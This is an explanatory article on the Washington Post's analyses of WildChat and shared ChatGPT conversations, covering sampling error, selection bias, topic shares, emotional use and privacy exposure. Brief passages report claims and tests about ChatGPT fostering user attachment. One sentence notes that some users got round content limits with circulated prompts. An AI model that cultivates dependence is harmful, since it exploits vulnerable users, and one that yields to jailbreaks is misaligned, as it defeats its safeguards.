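# The Washington Post's data analyses of what people ask AI chatbots

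## Why chatbot use is hard to measure, and what the Post tried to find out

The Washington Post has twice analyzed large collections of real conversations with AI chatbots to find out what people ask them. The first analysis, published in August 2024, used WildChat, a public dataset of conversations with free chatbots built on OpenAI's models. The users had agreed to have their conversations published. The second, published in November 2025, used 47,000 shared chats, which are ChatGPT conversations for which the user created a link that others can open. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the best known of these chatbots, in November 2022. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that more than 1 billion people now use it.

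Anyone can count the public posts on a social network, but ChatGPT conversations stay between the user and the company unless the user shares them, which is rare. Researchers run surveys instead, but Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a study largely from OpenAI, warn of bias when people report their own use. For example, someone who asked a chatbot about a rash and then about a recipe may report only the recipe. Surveys also don't give researchers any conversations to read.

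### Where outsiders get conversations

People outside the companies therefore depend on three sources, one of which is the companies' own studies. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have both published statistics on how people use their chatbots. These companies have by far the most data, and they decide what the public learns from it.

Public datasets are another source. Researchers offer a free chatbot and ask users for permission to publish what they type. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, describe such projects as a response to the companies' control of the data. How researchers collect a dataset also affects what it contains. Gupta and colleagues give the example of LMSYS, collected from a website where users compare answers from anonymous chatbots and pick the better one. People comparing chatbots probably type different things from people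 who need help with a task, such as writing a cover letter.

Users also make some chats public themselves by creating a link. Some of these links end up in web archives, where a reporter can find them, and some of the users probably never expected that.

### The Post's articles and its deal with OpenAI

Jeremy B. Merrill and Rachel Lerman wrote the Post's first analysis, *What do people really ask chatbots?*, in August 2024. They wrote that almost two years after ChatGPT's release, there was still "little insight" into how people used chatbots in practice. In September 2025, Gerrit De Vynck reported for the Post on OpenAI's usage study, in an article that the Australian site The Nightly ran as *ChatGPT's most searched*. De Vynck and Merrill wrote the second analysis, *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here's what people really use it for*, published on November 12, 2025. Follow-up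 pieces looked at ChatGPT's writing style and at its answers to health questions, which a doctor graded.

Between the two analyses, the Post became a business partner of OpenAI, the company it was covering. Under an agreement they announced on April 22, 2025, ChatGPT shows summaries and quotes from Post articles, with links to the originals (OpenAI, 2025). They did not disclose the financial terms, according to Engadget's *The Washington Post partners with OpenAI to bring its content to ChatGPT*. Digiday noted that the announcement covers only the display of articles, whereas OpenAI's earlier deals with the publishers Axel Springer and Time explicitly let it train models on their content.

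De Vynck and Merrill disclose the partnership in their article. They downloaded the chats from the Internet Archive, an online library that preserves web pages, rather than getting them through the partnership. The article is also critical of ChatGPT. The deal is still relevant, particularly because the reporters also used OpenAI's published methods and models to sort some of the chats.

### OpenAI's own count

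Merrill and Lerman had little to compare their results with in 2024, but De Vynck and Merrill could compare theirs with a study by Chatterji and colleagues, released as a working paper on September 15, 2025. Six of its seven authors list OpenAI as an affiliation, some alongside Duke or Harvard. The study used a random sample of messages that people sent on ChatGPT's consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025. Sherwood News put the sample at about a million messages.

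The authors used a large language model, the same kind of program that produces ChatGPT's answers, to sort the messages into categories by fixed instructions, and no human read them. For each sampled message, the model also received up to ten earlier messages from the same conversation, because a request like "make it shorter" is meaningless alone. It assigned each message one of about two dozen labels, which the authors grouped into broader topics. In a separate step, it labeled whether the message was likely part of somebody's job. To test this classifier, the authors compared its labels with human judgments on messages from WildChat, which people were free to read.

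Three topics dominated the results: practical guidance (how-to advice, tutoring, brainstorming, health and fitness), writing, and seeking information. Programming made up only 4.2% of messages, relationships and personal reflection 1.9%, and games and role-play 0.4%. De Vynck noted that the last category includes requests for the chatbot to act as an "AI girlfriend".

The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to more than 70% in about a year, but this category includes more than leisure. Under instructions that OpenAI has published, the classifier only judges whether a message is likely part of "work/employment", so college homework counts as non-work.

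The study also leaves out many people. United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT* reports that it excludes business and education accounts, users under 18 and anyone who was not logged in. Sherwood News reports that it also excludes people who had refused to let OpenAI train its models on their messages.

OpenAI has since turned the study into an ongoing data series, OpenAI Signals. The newest edition, from October 26, 2026, covers July 2024 to September 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reviewed all 24 of its spreadsheets for the marketing news site PPC Land. Writing's share has fallen the most among the large topics, while requests to make or analyze images and other media have grown to 8.8%. Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Data*, reported that information seeking and writing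 now each make up about one message in five.

| Share of messages | Chatterji and colleagues, May 2024 to June 2025 | OpenAI Signals, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Practical guidance | 28.3% | 28.1% |
| Writing | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| Seeking information | 21.3% | about 20% |
| Computer programming | 4.2% | no separate figure (all technical help: 4.6%) |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% | no separate figure |
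| Games and role-play | 0.4% | no separate figure |
| Not related to work | more than 70% by June 2025 | 67.8% |

Personal use rose in both the old and new data series, but the bottom row appears to show a decline because it compares the end of one series with the end of the other. Rijo (2026) explains in *ChatGPT work requests fall to 32.2% as writing loses its top spot* that OpenAI enlarged its monthly sample from 300,000 messages to 1 million and restated the earlier months, so the new series doesn't match the old one. Within the new series, the share of non-work messages rose from 48.4% in July 2024 to 67.8% in September 2026.

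The 4.6% figure is the share of technical requests in the consumer version of ChatGPT, so it doesn't measure how much people program with AI overall. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's separate tool for programmers, and OpenAI says there that the data likely underrepresent business and technical uses.

### What outsiders cannot check

OpenAI is fairly open about its method. It publishes the classifier's instructions word for word. *OpenAI Signals v3.0* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) includes monthly shares that anyone can download, and Chatterji and colleagues provide the original study's code on request. The company does not release the messages because they are private, so nobody outside can check whether a sample of messages labeled "health" fits that label.

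The examples in the instructions give some idea of how much the results depend on the labels. OpenAI files "How do black holes work?" under tutoring, which belongs to practical guidance, but "What is regenerative agriculture?" under seeking information. That distinction matters less than how OpenAI sorts more personal messages. "Give me tips for reducing stress" goes under health and self-care, and asking the chatbot whether it has feelings counts as a question about the model, so neither adds to the 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection. The question "what should I do for my 10th anniversary?" does, although it isn't a request for emotional support. Equally sensible labels could produce a noticeably different number.

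Gupta and colleagues write that recent reports by OpenAI and Anthropic never mention erotic or pornographic content, although news coverage and earlier research leave little doubt that people use chatbots for it. They acknowledge that the companies may have included such chats in a broader category, but conclude that "we have reason to doubt what they disclose".

They are right that none of OpenAI's labels is for erotic use. An explicit story would presumably go under fiction, and an explicit scene under role-play. It is harder to say whether that amounts to concealment. Most of the study is about work and economic value, and the researchers may not have cared to separate erotica from other fiction. Either way, OpenAI's figures cannot be used to work out how common erotic use is. The sample may also be missing some of these chats, since people who have them have more reason than most to refuse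 to let OpenAI train on their messages, which excludes them from the sample.

The Post's De Vynck and Merrill had an AI model sort 2,000 of their chats by OpenAI's methods, so their results can be compared with OpenAI's figures. But where they used OpenAI's labels, their analysis has the same gaps as those labels.

### Units, chance and selection

Comparing these percentages requires knowing what each one is a percentage of. The unit of counting is what a statistic counts once, such as a message, a conversation, a user's first prompt of the day, or a user. If ten people use a chatbot on the same day, nine might ask one homework question each while the tenth sends 41 messages in one role-playing conversation. Role-play would then make up 82% of the messages (41 of 50) but 10% of the conversations. If the tenth person had opened a new conversation for every message, role-play would also make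 up 82% of the conversations, and only a count of users or first prompts would still give 10%.

OpenAI counts messages, the Post's 2025 analysis counts conversations, and its 2024 analysis focused on the first prompt a user sent each day. These units are easy to confuse. Chatterji and colleagues write in their abstract that the three largest topics account for nearly 80% of "all conversations", although they classified messages. OpenAI's announcement, *How people are using ChatGPT*, makes much the same mistake.

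Chance is the easier problem, because there is a formula for it. The Post's reporters could not read 47,000 conversations, so they read a random sample, and a different random sample would have given slightly different percentages. The margin of error is the range within which chance in drawing a random sample is likely to have moved a percentage. The usual formula is

margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

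where p is the share in the sample, written as a fraction, and n is the number of items in the sample. The factor 1.96 makes the range wide enough to contain the true share in about 95 of every 100 samples.

If a topic makes up 10% of a sample of 500 conversations, p(1−p) is 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09. Dividing by 500 gives 0.00018, the square root of that is about 0.0134, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.026. The margin is about 2.6 percentage points either way, so the true share probably lies between 7.4% and 12.6%. Halving the margin to 1.3 points would require reading 2,000 conversations, four times as many.

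De Vynck and Merrill give a single margin of error of 4.36 percentage points for the 500 conversations that people sorted by topic. That matches the formula for a share of 50%, where the margin is widest, with a small correction because the 500 came from a set of only 47,000. For most of their topics, the real margin is smaller. But a sample of 500 is too small to measure rare topics. If a topic makes up 0.4% of conversations, the sample will contain about two of them, and the formula gives a margin larger than the share itself.

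The formula accounts only for random sampling error. It leaves out the classifier's mistakes. It also leaves out selection bias, which arises when the available conversations differ systematically from conversations in general. All three sources of chats have some selection bias. OpenAI's sample lacks people who opted out, public datasets include only people willing to have their chats published, and shared chats are the ones somebody thought worth showing. De Vynck and Merrill say their collection may not reflect how people use ChatGPT overall.

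The resulting error can be large. Suppose that 10% of all ChatGPT conversations are about philosophy, and that users share those at three times the rate of others. Philosophy would then make up 25% of shared chats. A reporter who read a random 500 shared chats would typically find about 25%, with a margin of error of 3.8 points. Reading a million would cut the margin to under a tenth of a point, but the estimate would still be about 15 points too high for ChatGPT as a whole.

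## The 2024 analysis of WildChat conversations

### How researchers built WildChat

Zhao, Ren and colleagues built the dataset described in *WildChat* (2024) by putting two free chatbots on Hugging Face, a website where programmers share AI models and data. One ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and the other on the more capable GPT-4. Most of the researchers worked at Cornell University or the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit.

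Users didn't need an account, but they had to consent twice. The first screen explained that the researchers would collect, use and share the conversations. A pop-up then asked users to confirm the statement "I agree that my data may be published or shared". Gupta and colleagues wonder how many people read the agreement or understood what it could lead to.

Between April 9, 2023, and May 1, 2024, the researchers used the chatbots to collect 1,039,785 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses, the numbers that identify internet connections. They ran software to remove names, phone numbers and other personal details, and replaced each IP address with a code that lets others link conversations from the same connection without learning the address. Most studies of WildChat treat each code as a user, although one person can use several connections or share one with others.

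About 53% of the messages were in English. Russia and China were the largest sources after the United States.

### From 200,000 conversations to 458

Merrill and Lerman started from nearly 200,000 English-language conversations. They kept only each user's first prompt of each day, which left nearly 40,000. If they removed nothing else at this step, users averaged about five conversations per day of use. They then drew a random sample of 458 and sorted it by topic.

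The reporters may have included only users in the United States, but their introduction describes the conversations as English-language and doesn't mention a country. WildChat has far more than 200,000 English conversations: *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) puts the number at 478,498, and Gupta and colleagues count 573,453. The reporters must have applied another filter or used a smaller version of the dataset. A limit to American users would fit, since Zhao and colleagues trace 21.6% of WildChat to the United States. That would be about 225,000 conversations, or somewhat fewer if only those in English are counted. The match is suggestive but could be a coincidence.

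### Sex, homework and the margin of error

Creative writing and role-play was the largest category, at 21% of the sample. It included fan fiction, film scripts, jokes and poems, according to a summary by the German site Basic Thinking (2024). The table gives the shares that Merrill and Lerman reported, with margins of error calculated with the usual formula for a sample of 458.

| Topic | Share of sample | Margin of error (percentage points) |
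|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and role-play | 21% | ±3.7 |
| Homework | 18% | ±3.5 |
| Search and other inquiries | 17% | ±3.4 |
| Work and business | 15% | ±3.3 |
| Coding | 7% | ±2.3 |
| Sex | more than 7% | about ±2.3 |
| Personal questions | about 5% | ±2.0 |

With these margins, creative writing could be anywhere from about 17% to 25% of the 40,000 first prompts, and homework from about 14% to 22%. To find out whether one topic really beats another, though, it is better to calculate a margin for the gap between them. If each conversation has only one topic, the formula is

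margin for the gap = 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. For creative writing and homework this gives 5.7 points, but the gap is only 3 points, so homework might well be the more common topic. Search might be too. Creative writing leads work by 6 points, just over the margin of 5.5, and rounding in the published percentages could account for that. The sample does establish that work was more common than coding, since that gap is 8 points and its margin is 4.2.

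The article's full headline is *What do people really ask chatbots? It's a lot of sex and homework*. Homework was common enough to justify the headline, but sex accounted for only about one in 14 first prompts, or some 32 conversations in the sample. Creative writing, search and work were each at least twice as common as sex. Sex and homework together made up about a quarter of the sample, or less if some conversations were counted under both sex and another topic, as a sexual story could be.

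Other outlets strengthened the headline's emphasis when they picked up the story. VICE's *People Mostly Use AI for Homework Help and Erotic Fiction* contrasted people who use AI to change the world with the "vast majority" who use it for schoolwork and sex. The article's own figures for those uses, 18% and 7% respectively, contradict its title.

Sexual content is nevertheless a notable part of WildChat. Zhao and colleagues ran users' messages through two automated filters for offensive or explicit material, and 10.5% were flagged by at least one. Nearly nine in ten of the messages that OpenAI's filter flagged were sexual. Some users tried to get round the models' content limits with prompts that circulated on social media.

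### How heavy users change the share of fiction

The 21% figure for creative writing depends heavily on how conversations are counted. Gupta and colleagues had an AI model label the English conversations in WildChat and found that 34% contained a request for fiction. When they counted only one conversation per user, the share fell to 7.1%.

A small number of heavy users account for most of the difference. Among people who asked for fiction, 2% produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. Gupta and colleagues estimate that about 10,000 people asked for fiction, so the 2% would be roughly 200 people with more than 156,000 conversations between them, over a quarter of all English conversations in WildChat.

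Many of these users asked for nearly the same story again and again. One submitted more than 30 similar prompts about a news editor who travels back to 1994 to stop her parents' marriage, with changes such as a different school or an added magical scarf. Gupta and colleagues call people who do this for long periods "infinite story demanders". The researchers suspect that some were dissatisfied with the results, but that many enjoyed reading the variations.

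The Post's method reduces the influence of heavy users but doesn't remove it. Someone who requests five stories a day on 60 days adds 300 to a count of all conversations, 60 to a count of first daily prompts, and one to a count with one conversation per user. This is consistent with the Post's 21% falling between 34% and 7.1%, although the three figures also use different samples and definitions.

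*Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern with a different set of labels. In a random sample of 1,000 WildChat conversations, story writing was the most common task. In a sample of 5,000 with at most one conversation per IP address and no near-identical openings, it ranked behind explanations, looking up information, writing code and editing text.

The figures also depend on how each study defines its categories. Gupta and colleagues count anything "imaginative, speculative, or not grounded in real-world facts", including role-play, erotica and even a question about how a television character's life might have gone differently. Zhao and colleagues report a much higher figure, 61.9%, but for "assisting/creative writing", a name that suggests the category also covers help with ordinary writing, such as a cover letter, which the Post would have counted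 as work. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) looked only for requests for stories. They used a later release of WildChat with 4.8 million conversations and left out prompts shorter than 20 words.

| Study | What it counted | What qualified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Opening exchanges of English conversations, from a sample of 1,000 | "Assisting/creative writing" | 61.9% |
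| Gupta and colleagues | All English conversations | Fiction, broadly defined | 34% |
| Merrill and Lerman | Users' first prompts of the day, sample of 458 | Creative writing and role-play | 21% |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | English prompts of at least 20 words, later release | Stories | 10.8% |
| Gupta and colleagues | One English conversation per user | Fiction, broadly defined | 7.1% |

The 34% figure is better for describing how the chatbots were used overall. To judge what a typical user wanted, the 7.1% is more useful because 200 enthusiasts can't dominate it. But it isn't the share of users who ever asked for fiction. If the researchers pick one conversation per user at random, someone who asked for a story in one of ten conversations has only a one-in-ten chance of being counted as a fiction user.

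### Whether WildChat users are typical

Merrill and Lerman wrote that researchers consider the conversations "largely representative" of how people use chatbots such as ChatGPT. But they cautioned that the chatbots were anonymous and that their users were probably more technical than most people.

Zhao and colleagues, who built the dataset, discuss both problems. They suspect that most users had some connection to the IT industry, since the chatbots were on Hugging Face, and that this could inflate the number of coding questions. Links on Reddit may also have brought in too many people from particular communities. Anonymity may have attracted people who wanted conversations they would avoid on a site that requires an account. Zhao and colleagues claim that WildChat comes closer to real use than earlier datasets, which is a weaker claim than the Post's.

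Mireshghallah and colleagues suggest that some people may also have used WildChat because it hid their IP addresses from OpenAI, which they feared would block them for forbidden requests. If many did, the Post's figure for conversations about sex would be too high for ChatGPT as a whole.

Later comparisons also count against the "largely representative" claim. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared WildChat with 2024 conversations from about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and concluded that WildChat "does not represent typical user–AI interactions". The table compares people who used either service on ten days or fewer.

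| Subject | WildChat | Bing Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing and editing | 21.6% | 3.5% |
| Programming | 14.5% | 5.1% |
| Travel | 0.6% | 3.2% |
| Shopping | 0.6% | 1.7% |

Some of this gap exists because Bing Copilot was part of a search engine. In the first days of the study, simple factual lookups made up 62% of its tasks. People who open a search engine are less likely to want a poem, so the comparison probably exaggerates how far WildChat differs from ChatGPT.

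The 21.6% is also surprisingly high for light users if a few heavy users wrote most of the fiction. The way each study identified users may partly explain this. Hicke and Tomlinson treated every coded IP address as a user, so a heavy user who often changed networks would look like several light ones. Gupta and colleagues tried to correct for this by merging addresses in the same state that had sent very similar prompts. The two studies also covered different languages and used different labels, which makes it hard to tell how much of the gap the merging explains.

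For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) paid 300 people to request their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donate them, which provided a comparison with WildChat. The donors wrote most of their messages without knowing that researchers would read them, whereas WildChat users knew from the start that their messages might become public. The most common topics in the donated histories were health (10.1%) and finance (9.4%).

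The donated conversations were also longer, averaging six exchanges, compared with 2.6 for WildChat users who met the same minimum for activity. But the donors weren't typical either, because they all had at least 100 conversations and had signed up to a website that pays people to take part in studies.

Another problem with the larger release of WildChat is that some of its users were probably programs rather than people. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) estimates that over 200,000 of its conversations came from a single source, most likely an automated program. Hicke and Tomlinson found huge spikes of near-identical prompts late in the collection period, so they used only conversations from before September 2024. The Post published its analysis before then. Its rule of one prompt per user per day would also have limited the effect of any program that sent thousands of requests from one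 address.

Even a careful study of this release can reach very different results. Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, sorted 37,845 Australian conversations into OpenAI's categories. Translation was the most common category, and most conversations were related to work, partly because the researchers counted academic tasks as work.

On balance, the Post's list of topics is more reliable than its percentages. Homework, writing, search, work and coding also appear in OpenAI's data. The share of creative writing is much harder to generalize to ChatGPT. Nothing in OpenAI's data suggests that a fifth of ChatGPT use is creative, although its figure of 0.4% for games and role-play isn't directly comparable because OpenAI counts stories under writing.

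### What users disclosed

WildChat users often typed in private information, although they had agreed to have their conversations published. Mireshghallah and colleagues found personally identifiable information in more than 70% of the 5,000 conversations they sampled, even after WildChat's creators had run software to remove it.

That figure overstates how many people revealed something about themselves. The detection software mostly found names of people and organizations, and it could not distinguish a user's neighbor from a character in a story. Some of the details it found were plainly real, however, including a passport number. People may also disclose details without realizing it. About half of the translation requests contained identifiable details, perhaps because people paste in a whole letter or email.

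The software also missed sensitive material that contained no name or number, such as a question about how much cannabis to put in a drink. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 look for topics that could harm or embarrass someone, including sexual preferences, health, drug use and job applications. They report that almost 15% of conversations touched on such a topic. Mireshghallah gives 21% in the slides for *Oversharing with LLMs is underrated*, a talk about the same study, and doesn't explain the difference. Both figures depend on a broad definition of sensitive topics, which also includes homework and fan communities.

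Some of the most sensitive details concerned people other than the users. A professor asked for a recommendation letter and included a student's grade. A teacher wanted a report card comment for a preschool child and gave enough detail for the researchers to find the school's website. Only the users had clicked through the two consent screens. Mireshghallah and colleagues reported the sensitive examples to WildChat's maintainers before publishing their study. The maintainers then took steps to remove them, according to Gupta and colleagues.

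## The 2025 analysis of 47,000 shared chats: topics, emotions and private details

### How the chats became public

For a short time, people sharing a ChatGPT conversation by link could also tick a box to make it "discoverable". Text beside the box explained that this allowed chats to appear in web searches, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore*.

Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI at first called the label "sufficiently clear" after the magazine Fast Company raised concerns about the feature. OpenAI removed the checkbox around the beginning of August 2025. Dane Stuckey, the company's chief information security officer, wrote that the feature gave people too many chances to share things by accident.

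OpenAI also worked to remove the chats from search engines, and nearly 50,000 disappeared from Google. But the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, still had copies. In Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025), the journalist Henk van Ess reported that he and the Belgian researcher Nicolas Deleur had found 110,000 ChatGPT conversations there. Mark Graham, who directs the Wayback Machine, told Van Ess that OpenAI hadn't asked for their removal, and that the archive would probably have granted such a request.

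It isn't clear how many of these users had ticked the box. In a podcast interview, Better Offline's *What People Actually Use ChatGPT For With Gerrit De Vynck* (2025), De Vynck said that users clicked to make a chat public, Google indexed it, and it then reached the Internet Archive. Van Ess writes that clicking "Share" was enough. If he is right, the archive also held chats from people who never agreed to appear in search results.

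### From 93,268 chats to 500

De Vynck and Merrill used a list that Van Ess had compiled to download 93,268 chats from the archive. They kept those from June 2024 onward that were mainly in English, according to langdetect, a free program that identifies languages. That left about half of them, roughly 47,000 chats, the latest from August 2025.

| Chats | How the Post examined them | What the results cover |
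|---|---|---|
| About 47,000 | Text searches | Email addresses, phone numbers, opening words of answers |
| 2,000, including the 500 below | AI models, following OpenAI's methods | Emotional content, OpenAI's topic categories |
| 500 | People | Topics |

Only the text searches, such as those for email addresses or answers that begin with "yes", cover all 47,000 chats in the headline figure. Sorting chats by topic or emotion takes judgment, so those percentages come from the samples, and most of the collection was never classified. De Vynck said he had read a few hundred chats himself.

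The 4.36-point margin of error follows from the sample of 500. For a share of 50%, the usual formula gives

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500) = 0.0438, or 4.38 points.

That formula is for a sample drawn from an unlimited number of chats. For a limited collection, statisticians multiply the margin by √((N−n)/(N−1)), where N is the size of the collection and n is the size of the sample. Here the factor is √(46,500/46,999), or about 0.995, which reduces the margin to 4.36. Using all 93,268 downloaded chats as N would give 4.37, so the reporters evidently drew their sample from the English ones.

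### What people talked about

More than 10% of the chats contained abstract discussions. That is a little over 50 chats in the sample of 500, with a margin of error of about 2.6 points. Some of the conversations De Vynck described on Better Offline would presumably count, such as those with users who believed they had invented a new form of mathematics.

De Vynck said search was perhaps the most common use, with people asking ChatGPT what they used to ask Google. Health questions also came up often. A few users had a business idea or a theory about the stock market and hoped ChatGPT would turn it into something they couldn't produce themselves. Some people grew frustrated when it mostly returned their own thoughts in more elaborate language.

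De Vynck and Merrill caution that abstract discussions, factual lookups and practical tasks were all more common in the chats they analyzed than in OpenAI's data. Selection bias could explain at least the higher share of abstract discussions, since a user who thinks ChatGPT has confirmed a theory of the universe is more likely to share the chat than one who asked it to shorten an email.

### Whether users mostly want advice and companionship

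After the article appeared, Slashdot's *Analyzing 47,000 ChatGPT Conversations Shows Echo Chambers, Sensitive Data* (2025) circulated a much stronger claim, quoting the Post as finding that people turn "overwhelmingly" to ChatGPT for "advice and companionship, not productivity tasks". The technology site took the text from a copy on Yahoo.

The figures don't support this. According to the same summary, only about one chat in ten seemed to involve emotional talk, role-play or a wish for social contact, and companionship is only part of that. Even if all of it counted as companionship, advice would have to make up another 40% of chats for the two to reach half, and "overwhelmingly" implies far more than half.

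Advice could be that common only if defined very broadly. Chatterji and colleagues classified 28.3% of messages as practical guidance, which includes tutoring and brainstorming as well as advice. Adding the Post's 10% gives about 38%, well short of a majority. This sum is crude because the two studies use different units and some chats would belong in both groups. The reporters' caution about practical tasks also makes the phrase "not productivity tasks" hard to defend.

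The claim may come from treating everything outside work as personal. Most ChatGPT messages are unrelated to work, but that includes questions such as when a football game starts, which aren't companionship.

### What the emotional 10% counts

De Vynck and Merrill used OpenAI's GPT-4o model to identify emotional chats, with a method from *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025). That study, by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, looked at "affective use", or using a chatbot for emotional reasons, such as seeking support or managing a mood.

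The study's 25 classifiers are sets of instructions for a language model. Five of them check a whole conversation for a broad theme: loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, self-esteem or dependence on the chatbot. If the model finds one of these themes, it runs the narrower classifiers linked to that theme on each message. Most of the 20 narrower classifiers check what the user writes, for example whether the user shares a personal problem or prefers the chatbot to friends. Others check ChatGPT's replies, for example whether it calls the user "honey".

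A single message, even an undramatic one, is enough for the whole conversation to count. The study's examples of affectionate language include "Thank you for being here".

This rule makes long conversations more likely to count by mistake. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of messages. It would then flag about 5% of conversations with five messages, but about 39% of those with 50. Phang and colleagues offer a correction, which asks how often a few messages picked at random would include a flagged one:

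adjusted score = 1 − C(N−m, K) / C(N, K)

Here N is the number of messages checked, m is the number flagged, K is the number picked, and C(N, K) is the number of ways to pick K messages out of N. If one message out of 50 is flagged and K is 5, the conversation scores 0.1 instead of 1. The researchers still report the uncorrected figures, which are easier to interpret.

The Post's 10% also covers role-play, which isn't among the 25 classifiers. The model was instructed to ignore fictional stories. The reporters used the newer model GPT-5 to sort the same 2,000 chats into OpenAI's topic categories, and they may have added role-play from those.

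For a share of 10% in a sample of 2,000, the margin of sampling error is about 1.3 points. The classifiers' definition of an emotional chat probably affects the result more. It also helps explain why the Post's figure is so much higher than OpenAI's 1.9% for relationships and personal reflection. If a user mentions a divorce in one of 20 messages, the whole chat can count as emotional, even though only 5% of its messages do.

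### Emotional reliance is much rarer

Talking about feelings is different from emotional reliance, which is dependence on a chatbot for support or attachment. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes the worrying form as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. For example, someone who stops seeing a sister because ChatGPT is better company may be emotionally reliant, while someone who asks for help with an apology to her is talking about emotions.

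| Figure | Share of | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% (the Post) | Shared chats | Talk about emotions, role-play or social interaction |
| 1.9% (Chatterji and colleagues) | Messages | Relationships and personal reflection |
| 0.15% (OpenAI) | Users active in a given week | Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment |
| 0.03% (OpenAI) | Messages | The same signs |

De Vynck cites OpenAI's figure of 800 million users, of whom 0.15% would be about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI warns that its estimate could change considerably, because small differences in method have a large effect when a behavior is this rare. The Post's sample was too small to check the estimate. If 0.15% of shared chats showed such attachment, 2,000 of them would include about three.

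The chats also can't show how many people are emotionally attached. They come without user names, so the reporters could not reliably tell whether ten emotional chats came from ten people or from one. Heavy users account for much of the emotional use. Phang and colleagues studied about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode. For most classifiers, the majority of these users triggered them rarely or never, while a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations.

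### Whether ChatGPT is trained to encourage attachment

Lee Rainie, director of the Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University, told the Post that "ChatGPT is trained to further or deepen the relationship". Elon University's *Lee Rainie quoted in The Washington Post about emotional attachments and ChatGPT* gives a fuller quotation, in which he also calls the incentives toward intimacy "very clear".

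OpenAI describes its aim as the opposite. In its statement of October 27, 2025, two weeks before the Post's article, the company wrote that it teaches its models to encourage real-world connection when a user shows signs of emotional reliance. In the statement's sample answer to a user who prefers AI to people, ChatGPT says it wants to add to what people offer, not replace it.

OpenAI's tests suggest this was a recent improvement. In difficult conversations about emotional reliance, the updated GPT-5 behaved as intended 97% of the time, compared with 50% for the version released in August. OpenAI chose these conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use would be lower. The Post's chats end in August 2025, before the update, so Rainie's criticism fits the ChatGPT in those chats better than the later one.

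The chats can show that ChatGPT answered warmly, but not why OpenAI trained it that way. An experiment in the study by Phang and colleagues gives some evidence of how warmth affects users. The researchers assigned people to use a text version of ChatGPT, a voice with an engaging personality or a voice with a neutral one for 28 days, and 981 participants finished. The engaging voice expressed more emotion than the neutral one, but its users didn't clearly express more than the neutral voice's users did.

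The text version triggered the classifiers for ChatGPT's own emotional behavior more often than even the engaging voice did, which fits Rainie's view better. People who used ChatGPT longest also reported more emotional dependence by the end, but that may be because lonely people use it more.

### Private details

De Vynck and Merrill found more than 550 different email addresses and 76 phone numbers that users typed into the chats. If each address came from a different chat, about one chat in 85 contained one. Some may have been business addresses rather than private ones.

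A search for addresses and numbers misses much of what people would want to keep private. One father included names and locations when he asked for help with a letter to persuade his former wife to let him see their children. The reporters add that chats carry risks even if users don't make them public, because OpenAI keeps them and uses some of them to improve its models, and government agencies can seek access to them in investigations.

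For *Chatbot Confessions* (2026), Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues searched more broadly. They collected shared conversations from web archives and search engines in August 2025, so their ChatGPT chats probably overlap with the Post's. They used a language model to check 100,342 conversations for 44 kinds of private data, including addresses, health conditions and passwords, and found some in 8%. The share was 7% for ChatGPT and 37% for Microsoft Copilot, though there were far fewer Copilot chats.

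About three quarters of the problems were minor, such as a detail that could identify someone only when combined with others. But 247 were critical, a category that includes working passwords, identifiable health records and information about children.

The 8% is a rough estimate. Three privacy experts reviewed 200 of the conversations and found private data in 100. The model had missed 31 of those and wrongly flagged 14 of the other 100, often because it treated a city's name as private. Mollaeefar and colleagues expect unshared chats to contain more private data, since users considered the shared ones suitable to show someone.

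### Whether it was fair to use the chats

WildChat users had confirmed that their conversations could be published, while the people in the Post's collection had created a link and perhaps ticked a box. Slashdot readers disagreed about what that implies. One argued that anyone who creates such a link knows others can open it, and that the archive probably found the links on public sites such as Reddit. Another thought users expected nobody to see a chat unless they shared the link.

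The reader was guessing that most of the links came from Reddit. If they did, the users had already shown their chats to strangers, and the objection to using them would be much weaker. But OpenAI withdrew the checkbox, which suggests that we shouldn't assume users understood it. Willison (2025), in *The ChatGPT sharing dialog demonstrates how difficult it is to design privacy*, writes that a significant number of people had accidentally exposed private chats. De Vynck told Better Offline that thousands of people may not have known what would happen, and that OpenAI deserves "a lot of criticism" for it.

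The Post used the chats anyway, arguably with good reason. OpenAI controls nearly all other evidence of how people use ChatGPT, and a percentage based on 500 chats doesn't identify anyone. Describing or quoting individual chats is harder to justify. De Vynck said the reporters left out names that users had typed, but anyone with a copy of the collection could use a quotation to find the full conversation, including those names.

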